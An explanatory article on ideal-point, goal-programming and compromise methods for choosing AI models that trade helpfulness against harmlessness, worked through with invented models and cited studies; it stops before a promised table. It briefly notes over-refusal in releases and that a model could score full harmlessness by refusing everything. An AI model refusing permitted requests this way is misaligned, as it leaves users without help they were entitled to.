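# Ideal-point and compromise programming methods for trading off multiple AI values

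## Choosing between conflicting values by distance from an ideal

Ideal-point methods are techniques for choosing among options when no option is best on every measure of quality. The user defines an ideal result, which usually no available option reaches, and picks the option closest to it. The methods come from operations research, the applied mathematics of planning and management, and the best known are goal programming, compromise programming and TOPSIS. Planners have applied them to public health budgets and to the monitoring of oil transfers in ports. In AI, developers use the same arithmetic to train a language model on several rewards, researchers use it to combine the values of many people, and evaluators use it to rank finished systems.

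AI developers need some such method because the version of a system that is best in one respect is often not the best in another. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, put 28 language-model configurations through simulated tasks in which the model operates software tools for a user. A second model graded each run from 0 to 3, once for helpfulness and once for safety. With Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B as the grader, the most helpful configuration was a compressed version of Qwen 3 32B itself, at 2.81 for helpfulness and only 1.73 for safety. The safest was OpenAI's GPT-5, at 2.62 for safety and 2.49 for helpfulness. (A model is not the best judge of its own output, but the gap in safety is large.)

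Plaut also trained four smaller models for helpfulness, safety, or both. Models that gained on one value tended to lose on the other in a nearly linear trade-off (R² = 0.77), and training on both values only produced another point along that line. This doesn't prove that the two values inherently conflict, since an agent that looks up the missing facts before it acts typically earns full marks on both. Plaut's training data contained models that did well on both, but training did not produce that behaviour in the smaller models.

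*EvoPref* (2026) also reports a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Its method evolves a population of model variants instead of training a single model. Some variants scored above 0.85 for helpfulness with 0.76 for harmlessness, while others scored above 0.95 for harmlessness with 0.72 for helpfulness. Across the population, the correlation between the two was −0.67. Commercial releases involve similar trade-offs. On one set of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more requests that it should have answered. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its filters would block some harmless uses. Developers already make these trade-offs, and an ideal-point method is one way to make them by rule.

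### Three invented models

Three hypothetical AI models each have a score from 0 to 100 for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Model A scores (95, 60), model B (76, 74) and model C (62, 92). Helpfulness and harmlessness are the *objectives*, the qualities that someone scores and wants more of. Objectives are usually called *criteria* when the task is to rank a fixed list of options.

An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All three models are Pareto-optimal. A has the highest helpfulness and C has the highest harmlessness, so no other model matches either of them on both objectives. B beats A on harmlessness and C on helpfulness, each by 14 points, so neither matches B on both. A fourth model at (70, 70) would not be Pareto-optimal, because B is better on both objectives.

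This test removes the plainly inferior options but doesn't help a developer who can release only one model choose among the rest. The number of options it removes varies widely. In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) applied a lenient version, in which a model drops out only if another model is strictly better on every objective, to votes from Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous chatbot answers. With five objectives, 3 of 35 models survived. On a related set of votes about search tools, with nine objectives, 5 of 8 survived. In Plaut's figures, under the ordinary definition, 4 of the 28 configurations are Pareto-optimal, including both the most helpful one and the safest.

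The *ideal point* is the vector of best values for each objective taken separately. Yu and Leitmann (1974), in *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution*, who also call it the utopia point, take the best value that the available options reach on each objective. For A, B and C that would be (95, 92), a model with A's helpfulness and C's harmlessness. A more demanding choice is the top of both scales, (100, 100), which also keeps the arithmetic simple. The *anti-ideal point* is the opposite corner, the worst value among the options on each objective, here (62, 60). A *shortfall*, written d_i, is how far an option lies below the reference point on objective i. From (100, 100) the three models fall short as follows:

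| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Shortfalls from (100, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | (5, 40) |
| B | 76 | 74 | (24, 26) |
| C | 62 | 92 | (38, 8) |

### The recipe

Nearly every method in the family follows the same steps. The user chooses a *reference point* to measure from, which may be an ideal or a set of more modest targets. Next comes *normalization*, which rescales the scores so that objectives in different units can go into one sum. (The invented models already share a 0 to 100 scale, though whether a point of helpfulness and a point of harmlessness are the same size is another matter.) The user then gives each objective a weight w_i, combines the weighted shortfalls into a single distance, and takes the option with the smallest distance. The general formula is

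$$D = \left(\sum_i w_i\, d_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The number p, the *distance exponent*, sets how the shortfalls combine:

- p = 1 adds up the weighted shortfalls.
- p = 2 gives straight-line distance, so that one large shortfall costs more than several small ones with the same total.
- p = infinity keeps only the largest weighted shortfall, which is the *Chebyshev distance*.

With both weights at 1, for example, B's distance at p = 2 is the square root of 24² + 26², or about 35.4.

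As p grows in this formula, the weights lose their effect because w_i raised to the power 1/p tends to 1. Büsing, Goetzmann and Matuschke (2011), in *Compromise Solutions in Multicriteria Combinatorial Optimization*, avoid this by multiplying each shortfall by its weight before raising it to the power p. At infinity, their distance is the largest value of w_i d_i, which is the usual convention. The two formulas agree when p = 1. For values of p between 1 and infinity, a weight in one is a power of the weight in the other, so a stated weight of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

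If p is finite and every weight is positive, the option nearest the ideal is Pareto-optimal. Any option that was at least as good on every value and better on at least one would have no larger shortfalls and at least one smaller one, so it would be nearer. This guarantee weakens at p = infinity, because the distance depends only on the largest weighted shortfall, and an inferior option can tie with a better one.

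### Why not just add up the scores?

The obvious alternative is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. It is the simplest *scalarization* (a method for turning several objectives into one number), and it needs no ideal point. With positive weights, it too always picks a Pareto-optimal option.

A weighted sum cannot pick every such option. With equal weights, models A, B and C average 77.5, 75 and 77, so A wins. A wins whenever helpfulness gets more than about 49 percent of the weight, and C wins when it gets less. No choice of weights makes B the winner, because B lies slightly below the straight line joining A and C, and a weighted sum never picks an option below such a line. Goetzmann's *The Power of Compromise* gives a starker case, in which three driving routes score (1, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 1) on time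 and money, where lower is better. The balanced route never wins, and at equal weights its total is 12, against 11 for each of the others.

Minimizing distance from an ideal can select the option in the middle. With equal weights, B is the nearest of the three models to the ideal at p = 2 and p = infinity, but not at p = 1. At p = 1, the distance is the weighted sum of the ideal scores minus the weighted sum of the actual scores. The first sum is the same for every option, so minimizing the distance is equivalent to maximizing the weighted sum of the actual scores, and the ideal point does not affect the choice.

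When p is above 1, the rate at which one objective trades against another depends on the model's current scores. A weighted sum fixes that rate, so with equal weights a point of harmlessness is worth a point of helpfulness whether a model scores 20 or 90. Model A is 5 points short of the ideal on helpfulness and 40 short on harmlessness. At p = 2, one more point of harmlessness would reduce its distance from the ideal eight or nine times as much as one more point of helpfulness. This limits *compensation*, in which a gain on one objective makes up for a loss on another. As A's harmlessness gets worse, its excellent helpfulness makes up for less and less of the loss.

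A weighted sum can never choose B. Büsing and colleagues count this as a fault, since a weighted sum can select a very lopsided option when a balanced one scores only slightly lower. Whether it is a fault depends on what the scores mean. If a point is worth the same wherever it falls, then B is a slightly worse model than A and nobody should regret passing it over. The case for using a distance instead rests on the belief that a large failure on one value is worse than the same amount of failure spread over two. That belief is plausible for harmlessness, but it is a value judgment that doesn't follow from the geometry.

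Another argument for reference points is that they are easier for people to set than weights. Yu and Leitmann explain that setting the weights in a weighted sum means deciding how many units of one objective to give up for a unit of another, which they call a very difficult task. Goetzmann adds that most people find it hard to see what a given set of weights will do, whereas a target level on each objective is easy to understand. This advantage is real but smaller than it looks, because most ideal-point methods also require weights. Büsing and colleagues proved that, for problems whose outcomes are whole numbers within fixed bounds, a large enough finite p makes every Pareto-optimal option the winner under some choice of weights, so whoever sets the weights can select any of these options.

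### Where the methods came from

Goal programming is the oldest branch. It began with *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming* (1955), by Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Robert Ferguson, which was about estimation, not values. The paper used linear programming, a technique for optimizing under linear constraints, to estimate parameters where least squares was difficult or impossible to apply. In *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations* (1975), Charnes and Cooper dated the idea to about 1952 and its name to 1961–62. By then the method was used to keep deviations from goals small, since a planner wants to meet goals "as closely as possible". The typical version minimizes a weighted sum of the absolute deviations. Charnes and Cooper traced the connection with curve fitting back to Roger Boscovich, a Jesuit astronomer who tried to fit lines to observations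 around 1750. They called their own method a "work horse", meant to be rugged and easy to use.

Compromise solutions began as a theory of group decisions. In *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems* (1973), Po-Lung Yu gave each member of a group a utility function, a numerical measure of how much that person likes each outcome. The utopia point would give every member their best outcome at once. Yu measured the "group regret" of a decision by its distance from that point and studied the decisions that minimize it. A year later, Yu and Leitmann used the words objective, criterion and utility interchangeably, so the same theorems cover one person with several aims and several people with one aim each. They also pointed out that M. E. Salukvadze's earlier solution for control problems, such as steering a system to a target, was the p = 2 case of Yu's. Milan Zeleny had meanwhile published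 a chapter titled "Compromise Programming", and he developed the approach further in *A concept of compromise solutions and the method of the displaced ideal* (1974).

Hwang and Yoon (1981) introduced TOPSIS, the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, in *Multiple attribute decision making*. The method ranks a fixed list of options by how close each one is to the ideal and how far it is from the anti-ideal.

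Yu and Leitmann, who were among the approach's inventors, described it as a defect that changing the scale of an objective has the same effect as changing its weight. If the three hypothetical models were rescored for harmlessness on a scale from 0 to 10, A's shortfall on that objective would shrink from 40 to 4, and A would be the nearest model to the ideal at every p, even though the weights stayed the same.

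Yu and Leitmann also calculated how much judgment a distance measure adds. Under Pareto-optimality, a change from any outcome counts as a worsening only if no objective gains from it, which covers 1/64 of the possible directions of change when there are six objectives. Under a compromise solution, at least half of the directions count as worsenings. Yu and Leitmann doubted that these extra judgments would usually reflect the preferences of the decision maker, who tends to have only partial views about such trades. They warned that an analyst may compute the nearest option correctly and the decision maker may still not want it.

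Yoon, who co-developed TOPSIS, later made a similar complaint. Yoon thought it undesirable that users can choose the distance function and whether to measure from the ideal or the anti-ideal, because different choices can rank the same options in conflicting orders. A developer who reports that model B came nearest to the ideal has therefore made at least four choices: a reference point, a scale, a set of weights and an exponent. Any of them can determine whether helpfulness or harmlessness takes priority.

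## The reference point: ideals, targets and goals

In goal programming, the user sets a target for each objective at a level they would settle for, rather than at an ideal, and the best option is the one that misses the targets by the least. *Multi-criteria decision analysis with goal programming in engineering, management and social sciences* (Colapinto, Jayaraman and Marsiglio, 2015) repeats a 1991 judgement that goal programming is the most widely used multi-criteria technique, and surveys its use in supplier selection, factory scheduling, investment portfolios and economics.

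The term "goal programming" was first used for a way of handling planning problems that have no solution. González-Pachón and Romero (2010), in *Goal Programming*, reproduce an example from Charnes and Cooper's 1961 textbook. A planner chooses two quantities, x₁ and x₂, under the hard limits 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 12 and 5x₁ ≤ 10. The plan should also make x₁ + x₂ at least 8 and x₂ − x₁ at least 4, but no plan meets all four requirements. Charnes and Cooper kept the limits and turned the other two requirements into goals, which the plan should approach as closely as the limits allow.

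### Targets and deviations

Let f_i be an option's score on objective i and t_i the target. Two numbers, neither of them negative, record the gap between score and target:

$$f_i + d_i - e_i = t_i$$

Here d_i is the shortfall, or under-achievement, and e_i is the excess, or over-achievement. At least one of them is zero, because a score can't be both below and above its target. Model A scores 60 for harmlessness against a target of 70, a shortfall of 10, and 95 for helpfulness against a target of 75, an excess of 20.

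The user then decides which deviations are unwanted. More helpfulness is better, so only a shortfall counts against a model. For cost, only an excess counts, and for a quantity that should hit its target exactly, both count. This decision changes the answer even in Charnes and Cooper's small problem. If only shortfalls count, the best plan is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 6, which falls 2 short of the first goal and exceeds the second by 2. If every deviation counts, the best plan is x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 4.8, which falls 2.4 short of the first goal in order to meet the second exactly, even though the second goal was only "at least 4".

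### Weighted, lexicographic and minimax forms

Goal programs differ in how they combine the unwanted deviations. When more of every objective is better, the *weighted* form minimizes the weighted sum of the shortfalls:

$$\min \sum_i w_i d_i$$

The *minimax* form, also called the Chebyshev form, minimizes the largest weighted shortfall, D:

$$\min D \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i d_i \le D \ \text{ for every } i$$

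The *lexicographic* form sorts the objectives into priority levels h₁ to h_Q and minimizes the shortfalls one level at a time:

$$\text{lex min} \left[\ \sum_{i \in h_1} w_i d_i\,,\ \ldots,\ \sum_{i \in h_Q} w_i d_i\ \right]$$

A lower level matters only among options that tie for best on every level above it, just as second letters affect alphabetical order only when the first letters match. In all three forms, users normally divide each deviation by a constant, such as the target itself, to put the objectives on one scale.

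Suppose that the developer of the three invented models sets goals of 75 for helpfulness and 70 for harmlessness. Model A misses the harmlessness goal by 10, model C misses the helpfulness goal by 13, and model B meets both. B therefore wins under all three forms, whatever positive weights the developer uses. With goals of 90 and 90, no model meets both, and each form picks a different winner:

| Form | A | B | C | Winner |
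|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, equal weights | 30 | 30 | 28 | C |
| Minimax, equal weights | 30 | 16 | 28 | B |
| Lexicographic, helpfulness first | 0, then 30 | 14, then 16 | 28, then 0 | A |

At p = 1, moving an ideal point has no effect on the choice, but a target can change it because exceeding a target earns no credit. A won the plain weighted sum at equal weights, but against a goal of 90 it gets no credit for its last 5 points of helpfulness. C loses credit for only 2 points of harmlessness, which puts it ahead in the weighted result.

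González-Pachón and Romero describe the weighted and minimax forms as opposite poles. The weighted form can produce a result that is extremely biased against one goal, while the minimax form can give up a lot of total achievement for the sake of balance. An extended version mixes them by minimizing

$$(1-\lambda)\,D + \lambda \sum_i w_i d_i$$

where λ runs from 0 (pure minimax) to 1 (pure weighted sum). With goals of 90 and 90, B wins until λ passes 6/7, and then C takes over. A never wins at any λ.

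### How strict a strict priority is

The lexicographic form suits people who say that one value comes first. Charnes and Cooper described its priorities as "preemptive" weights, meaning that no multiple of a lower-priority weight can equal a higher-priority one, so no gain on a lower level can compensate for a loss on a higher level.

How strict this rule is depends on the target. Suppose harmlessness comes first, with a goal of 70. B and C meet it, and A is eliminated. The helpfulness goal of 75 then decides between B and C, and B wins. If the developer raises the harmlessness goal to 90, only C meets it, so C wins before helpfulness is considered. It would still win if its helpfulness were 5 instead of 62. Two developers could therefore both say that harmlessness comes first but, with different goals, release very different models.

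González-Pachón and Romero describe lower-priority goals that never affect the result as redundant, "mere ornaments" for the model. Redundancy becomes likely when there are many priority levels or when targets lie near their ideal values, since few options then tie on the higher-priority goals. In 1989, Amador and Romero checked more than twenty published lexicographic applications and found that all but one had at least one redundant priority level. About half had two or more, and over a quarter of all the goals were redundant. The planners had presumably listed the lower goals because they cared about them.

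Economists object more generally that no continuous utility function can represent a lexicographic ordering. González-Pachón and Romero reply that this does not disqualify the method, and that the user should ask whether the preferences really are discontinuous. For AI systems, they often won't be. A developer who would give up a tenth of a point of harmlessness for 30 points of helpfulness does not hold a strict priority, even if one is written into the policy document, and should use weights.

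### Satisficing

The usual justification for targets comes from Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who argued in the 1950s that people in organizations do not maximize anything. They have incomplete information, limited resources and conflicting interests, so they aim for levels that would be satisfactory. Simon called this *satisficing*. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, adds that in Simon's account people learn their aspiration levels from experience and stop looking for a better outcome once they find one that meets those levels. They may then raise their aspirations, but usually only for the next decision.

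In goal programming, a target sets how much of an objective is enough. Each missing point below the target counts equally against an option, and points above it add nothing. González-Pachón and Romero consider these very strong assumptions. Many people cannot name a precise target, or don't want to, and many would say that how much a missing point matters depends on how far below the target they already are.

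Charnes and Cooper relaxed the assumptions with *goal intervals*, which replace the single target with a range and let the penalty grow at different rates on different stretches outside it. In their work for the US Coast Guard's environmental programme, the goal was to monitor between 20 and 40 percent of oil transfers. They based the shape of the penalty partly on an assumed relation between monitoring and spills and partly on the judgement of the programme's managers. An interval also suits objectives where too much is as bad as too little, such as the length of a chatbot's answers.

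### When two options both meet the goals

If a fourth model, E, scores (85, 80), it beats B by 9 points on helpfulness and 6 on harmlessness, so B is no longer Pareto-optimal. But against goals of 75 and 70, both models have shortfalls of zero, so all three forms of goal programming rate them equal. The developer may release B simply because the software listed it first.

Counting excess as a deviation is worse. B lies 1 point above the helpfulness goal and 4 above the harmlessness goal, while E lies 10 points above each. Plain distance from (75, 70) therefore ranks B above E, even though E scores higher on both values. Wierzbicki attributes the problem to the use of distance itself. Distance shrinks as a score rises toward the target but grows once the score passes it, so minimizing distance is safe only when the target can't be reached.

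Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, call this the most serious weakness of goal programming. A user who asks for something attainable gets exactly that, even when something better is available. The paper also shows that the same problem can occur when no option meets all the targets. In its example, there are two costs to minimize, with targets of 0 and 3, and the first cost can't go below 1. The outcomes (1, 3) and (1, 2) both miss the first target by 1 and meet the second, so goal programming can return (1, 3) even though (1, 2) is better. This happens because the second target is too easy.

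Defenders of goal programming have replied in two ways. The first is that the fault is easy to repair, and González-Pachón and Romero say that the critics exaggerated it. In 1980, Hannan published a test for whether a solution is Pareto-optimal. A year later, Masud and Hwang showed that it is enough to add one priority level at the bottom, where the program maximizes the sum of the wanted deviations. That sum is 1 + 4 = 5 for B and 10 + 10 = 20 for E, so the program chooses E. Tamiz and Jones, in *Goal programming and pareto efficiency* (1996), gave procedures for detecting inefficient solutions and two methods for restoring efficiency that use the decision maker's preferences.

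These repairs work, but they need information that the targets didn't contain. Masud and Hwang's extra level ranks the options that meet every goal by the unweighted sum of their scores. It assumes that a surplus point of helpfulness is worth as much as one of harmlessness, which is the kind of judgement that targets were meant to spare the user. This makes no difference when E is better than B on both objectives, but it would matter if two models met both goals and each beat the other on one.

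The other reply is that the tie may be correct. If 75 and 70 really are enough, E's extra points have no value and a user who ends up with B has lost nothing. Hannan returned to the dispute in *An assessment of some criticisms of goal programming* (1985), which examines how severe the method's shortcomings are and when its use is most defensible. In *Detection and Restoration of Pareto Inefficiency* (2010), Jones and Tamiz point out that goal programming has never been purely satisficing, because it also optimizes.

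The satisficing reply is hard to accept for helpfulness and harmlessness, because few developers would turn down a gain of 9 points in one and 6 in the other if they gave up nothing for it. The reply is more plausible where a score stops being informative above some level, for example because the remaining test questions have faulty answer keys. González-Pachón and Romero also mention an engineering argument from James Ignizio, who used goal programming in the early 1960s to place antennas for the Saturn/Apollo moon programme. In some engineering problems the Pareto-optimal designs are very unstable, so a slightly inferior design that tolerates small errors can be more sensible. That is a good reason to prefer B if B is known to be more stable than E, but stability is then a third objective and the developer should score it.

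### Rewarding improvement past the target

Andrzej Wierzbicki's *reference point method* keeps the targets but tries to beat them when possible. He developed it from about 1980 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, where researchers used it on environmental models. He describes the aim as "coming close or better". If the reference point is out of reach, the result should be close to it. If the point is just attainable, the result should match it, and if it can be exceeded on every objective, the result should do so.

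No ordinary distance does all three, so the method maximizes an *achievement function* instead. In its simplest version, with scores f_i, reference levels r_i and a small positive number ε, the function is

$$s = \min_i\,(f_i - r_i) + \varepsilon \sum_i (f_i - r_i)$$

The first term is the margin on whichever objective does worst against its reference level. Below the reference point it behaves like the minimax form, and above it, it keeps rising. With a reference point of (75, 70) and ε = 0.01, the four models score as follows:

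| Model | Margins over (75, 70) | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| A | +20, −10 | −9.90 |
| B | +1, +4 | 1.05 |
| C | −13, +22 | −12.91 |
| E | +10, +10 | 10.20 |

E now wins clearly, and its positive score also tells the developer that the targets were too modest.

Without the ε term, an inferior option can tie with a better one, as with the Chebyshev distance. A larger ε lets gains on one objective compensate more for losses on another. With ε = 0.01, a model can make up for losing one point on its worst objective only by gaining more than 101 points on the other, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100.

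Ogryczak and Lahoda showed how little separates this from goal programming. In the minimax form, they gave the excess a negative weight, so that it counts as a credit, and added a lower priority level that minimizes the weighted sum of shortfalls minus excesses. For objectives where more is better, and with the same weight on a shortfall as on an excess, the program is

$$\text{lex min} \left[\ \max_i\, w_i(d_i - e_i)\,,\ \ \sum_i w_i(d_i - e_i)\ \right]$$

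The result is Pareto-optimal for any targets and any positive weights. If another option were at least as good on every objective and better on one, its largest term would be no larger and its sum would be smaller, so it would have been the result instead. Ogryczak and Lahoda also proved that this program misses a target only when no available option meets all the targets. Goal programmers had always assumed that weights could not be negative, and allowing a negative weight removes the objection.

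Wierzbicki's method also replaces satisficing with optimization in the software, though the user can still satisfice. He compares the software to a perfect staff whose boss sets aspiration levels. If the levels are too high, the staff report the nearest result they can get. If the levels are too low, a satisficing staff would stop once they met them, but the perfect staff keep going and bring back something better than the boss asked for.

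Ogryczak (2001), in *On Goal Programming Formulations of the Reference Point Method*, notes that goal programming and the reference point method both express preferences through a target point. In goal programming the point holds the most desired values, while in the reference point method it holds levels that the user adjusts interactively. In the process described in Wierzbicki's earlier working paper, *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, the analyst reports the best result available for the stated levels and asks whether the decision maker accepts it or wants to change the levels. Like Goetzmann, Wierzbicki held that goals come more naturally to people than weights do. A shopper, for example, sets out to buy milk, bread and a shirt, and considers a toy for the child if there is money left.

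The psychological claim is plausible, though a shopping list is weak evidence for it. The case for the method's mathematical advantage is stronger. A weighted sum can never pick B from the original three models, but a reference point placed at B's scores, (76, 74), gives B an achievement of 0 and leaves A and C both near −14. Placing the reference point this way can select any Pareto-optimal option except those that gain very little on one objective by giving up a great deal on another. Once E joins the list, no reference point will select B, because E's margins are always larger than B's.

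Later versions let the user set two levels for each objective, an aspiration level that would be good to reach and a *reservation level* that the option should reach if at all possible. Scores run from 0 at the reservation level to 1 at the aspiration level. If the reservation level for harmlessness is 70 and the aspiration level is 90, B's 74 scores 0.2, E's 80 scores 0.5 and A's 60 scores below zero. This is closer to how developers talk about safety, usually with a minimum as well as an ambition.

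### The displaced ideal

Zeleny rejected fixed targets for a different reason. Zeleny held that people compare each option with the best they can see on each attribute, and that trying to get as close as possible to this perceived ideal is "the rationale of human choice". Voorneveld and van den Nouweland, in *An Axiomatization of the Euclidean Compromise Solution*, report that Zeleny stated this as an axiom. The ideal depends on the available options, so it changes when options are added or removed, and Zeleny called it the *displaced ideal*.

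When the ideal moves, the winner can change. With A, B and C available, the best observed scores are (95, 92). At p = 2, A lies 32 points from that ideal, B 26.2 and C 33, so B wins. If C becomes unavailable, the best remaining harmlessness score is B's 74, and the ideal falls to (95, 74). A is then 14 points short on harmlessness and B is 19 short on helpfulness, so A wins at every value of p. Withdrawing C reverses the order of A and B, even though C was not the winner and the scores of A and B have not changed. This is called a *rank reversal*, in which adding or removing one option changes the order of the others.

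When distance is measured from (100, 100), B beats A at p = 2 whether or not C is on the list, because removing an option does not change the other options' distances from a fixed point. Rubinstein and Zhou (1999), in *Choice problems with a 'reference' point*, proved a stronger result for convex sets of options. Given a fixed external reference point, choosing the nearest option is the only rule that satisfies both a symmetry condition and *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the requirement that discarding unchosen options should not change the choice. In one of their examples, the agreed site for a project may have become unavailable, so planners must pick another. Their model does not require Pareto-optimality, which is consistent with the problem with B and E, since the option nearest to a fixed point may be one that another option beats on every criterion.

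When the ideal point depends on the options, Voorneveld and van den Nouweland could keep only a weaker version of the requirement, in which discarding unchosen options doesn't change the choice as long as the ideal point stays the same. Removing C moves the ideal point, because C alone had the best harmlessness score. Adding E doesn't move it, because E doesn't beat the best existing score on any value.

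Zeleny would not have counted all this as a fault. In *The Attribute-Dynamic Attitude Model (Adam)*, he argued that the standard model, in which people trade attributes off at fixed rates, repeatedly failed to fit the evidence, and he looked for a rule that could explain why preferences change. A moving ideal can explain such changes, but it is harder to justify as a rule for choosing a system. C's presence shows that a harmlessness score of 92 is possible, which makes A's 60 look worse. But 92 is still possible if C drops out because its licence has expired, so an ideal that represents what is achievable should keep that score.

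Wierzbicki criticizes the displaced ideal on other grounds. Keeping the goals out of reach ensures a Pareto-optimal result, but it limits the user to unrealistic goals. The user therefore loses the main attraction of goal programming, the freedom to say what would be acceptable.

### Where an ideal point comes from

A developer who wants an ideal and not a target can take it from the ends of the scales, from the best scores observed among the options, or from the best score attainable by optimizing each objective alone. Suppose that a version of the invented models trained only for helpfulness would reach 98, and a version trained only for harmlessness would reach 99. At p = 2 with equal weights, the distances for the original three models are:

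| Reference point | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of the scales (100, 100) | 40.3 | 35.4 | 38.8 |
| Best attainable alone (98, 99) | 39.1 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Best observed (95, 92) | 32.0 | 26.2 | 33.0 |
| Targets (75, 70), shortfalls only | 10.0 | 0 | 13.0 |

B ranks first in every row, but A and C swap places. The two higher reference points leave A further behind on harmlessness, where it is weakest.

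The easiest reference point to choose is the best possible score on each scale, which also stays fixed. Any lower score then counts as falling short, which makes sense only if the best score is a meaningful goal. A model could score 100 for harmlessness by refusing every request, and on many tests the last few points reflect errors in the test. Using the best score as the reference point also means that the test's designer has decided how much of the value is enough, probably without meaning to.

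The ideal can be set to the best score observed among the systems being compared. GPT-5, the safest configuration in Plaut's tests, falls 0.38 short of the top safety grade but has no shortfall from this ideal. That is reasonable if GPT-5 is about as safe as current systems can be, but too lenient if all the systems compared are poor on safety. Observed scores often set the scale as well as the ideal, so adding a new system can change both.

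The standard way to find the ideal point in operations research, where a solver can search every feasible plan instead of a short list, is to optimize one objective at a time. This takes one extra optimization per objective. Wierzbicki points out that adding an objective leaves the existing parts of the ideal unchanged. Wierzbicki's *nadir point* takes the worst value on each objective among the Pareto-optimal options only, so adding a model that is worse than the others on every objective would lower the anti-ideal but not change the nadir. Adding an objective can change the nadir, however, because options that were inferior may become Pareto-optimal. The nadir is also difficult to compute exactly for more than two objectives.

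In AI, optimizing each objective alone usually means training a specialist model for each reward. This is expensive, and the results depend on the training method and budget. The ideal is then what the developer could have achieved on each objective by ignoring the others. This standard is demanding, and for harmlessness it may be perverse, since the best specialist could again be a model that refuses everything.

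Of these reference points, only a target explicitly sets how much is enough, which makes it easy to question and easy to rig. Goals of 75 and 70 favour B, or E if it is available and the method rewards improvement past the target. Goals of 90 and 60 make A the only model without a shortfall, and goals of 60 and 90 do the same for C. A developer who set the targets after seeing the scores could justify any of these choices.

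## Normalization: putting values on one scale

Unlike the three invented models, real systems rarely have all their scores on one scale. A safety test may report the percentage of harmful requests that a model refused, while a helpfulness test reports an average grade from 0 to 3. Any formula that makes a shortfall of 12 percentage points in safety comparable with a shortfall of 0.4 grades in helpfulness also sets how much helpfulness a given amount of safety is worth. Users often take the formula from a textbook or their software's default settings without noticing that they have chosen a trade-off between the two values.

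### Four formulas

For an option with score f on some objective, the usual choices are:

$$\text{min-max:}\ \ \frac{f - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}} \qquad\qquad \text{sum:}\ \ \frac{f}{\sum f}$$

$$\text{vector:}\ \ \frac{f}{\sqrt{\sum f^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{z-score:}\ \ \frac{f - \bar f}{\sigma}$$

The minimum, maximum, sums, mean f̄ and standard deviation σ (how widely the scores spread around their mean) are calculated across the options on the list. Min-max scaling gives the best option 1 and the worst 0. The sum formula turns each score into a share of the total. The vector formula, which TOPSIS normally uses, divides each score by the length of the vector formed by all the scores. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the mean.

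*Testing the Suitability of Vector Normalization Procedure in TOPSIS Method* (Bouhedja, Bouhedja and Benselhoub, 2024) counts 31 normalization formulas and reviews sixteen earlier comparisons of them. In one comparison from 2000, the same option came first under one formula and last under another. Eight of the sixteen studies found the vector formula best for TOPSIS, but another found the sum formula better. In a simulation of 4,800 random problems, dividing each score by the largest one produced the fewest rank reversals.

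Bouhedja and colleagues then ran their own test of twelve formulas on the choice of a wheel loader. They preferred the formula whose final scores varied least, which was again the vector formula. This is an odd standard, since a formula that gave every loader the same score would do best.

### Every scale contains a weighting

Each of the four formulas subtracts a constant (zero, in two cases) and divides by another constant, s_i. The subtraction moves the option and the ideal by the same amount, so it drops out of the shortfall. The division stays, and at p = 1 the distance becomes

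$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{d_i}{s_i} \;=\; \sum_i \frac{w_i}{s_i}\,d_i$$

Dividing an objective by s_i therefore has the same effect as changing its weight from w_i to w_i/s_i, which is the problem with scales that Yu and Leitmann complained about. At higher values of p, the weight still becomes w_i/s_i if it multiplies the shortfall before the power is applied, as in Büsing and colleagues' version. If it multiplies the shortfall afterwards, it becomes w_i/s_i^p, so at p = 2 halving s_i quadruples the weight.

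Every choice of s_i weights the values, including leaving the scores alone, which sets every s_i to 1. Dividing by the target, which is common in goal programming, has an unwanted side effect. A developer who raises the harmlessness target from 70 to 90 also makes each missing point count 22 percent less.

Under min-max scaling, equal weights give the same value to the whole gap between the worst and best observed scores on every objective. For models A, B and C, the gaps happen to be nearly equal, at 33 points on helpfulness and 32 on harmlessness, so the scaling barely changes the original trade-off.

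### A harmful model that changes the winner

Suppose that someone adds a fourth model, D, which scores 90 for helpfulness and 20 for harmlessness. Model A, at (95, 60), beats it on both, so nobody who could have A would want D. With min-max scaling over the models compared, both weights at 1 and p = 2, the results before and after are:

| Model | Scaled shortfalls without D | Distance | Scaled shortfalls with D | Distance |
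|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1.00) | 1.00 | (0, 0.44) | 0.44 |
| B | (0.58, 0.56) | 0.80 | (0.58, 0.25) | 0.63 |
| C | (1.00, 0) | 1.00 | (1.00, 0) | 1.00 |
| D | | | (0.15, 1.00) | 1.01 |

Adding D, a harmful model, changes the winner from B to A because it makes harmlessness count for less. The ideal moved when C was withdrawn, but here it stays the same because the best observed scores are still 95 and 92. Only the harmlessness range changes, growing from 32 points to 72, so A's 32-point shortfall from the ideal shrinks from 1.00 to 0.44 after normalization.

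At p = 1, a point of harmlessness counted as much as 1.03 points of helpfulness before D was added and 0.46 afterwards. To keep the old trade-off, the user would have to multiply the weight on harmlessness by 2.25. A would also win if a less bad system were added instead of D, as long as it scored 46 or less on harmlessness and between C and A on helpfulness. A's developer could arrange this by entering an old, unsafe version of its own model. Published rankings that scale scores over whichever systems they include have the same weakness.

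Discarding every option that is not Pareto-optimal before scaling does not always fix this problem. Here it removes D, and B wins again. But if D scored 96 for helpfulness instead of 90, it would be the most helpful model on the list, so it would not be discarded and A would still win.

The other formulas respond to D in different ways. Here each pair of divisors gives helpfulness first, and the last column shows which model is nearest to the best observed scores at p = 2:

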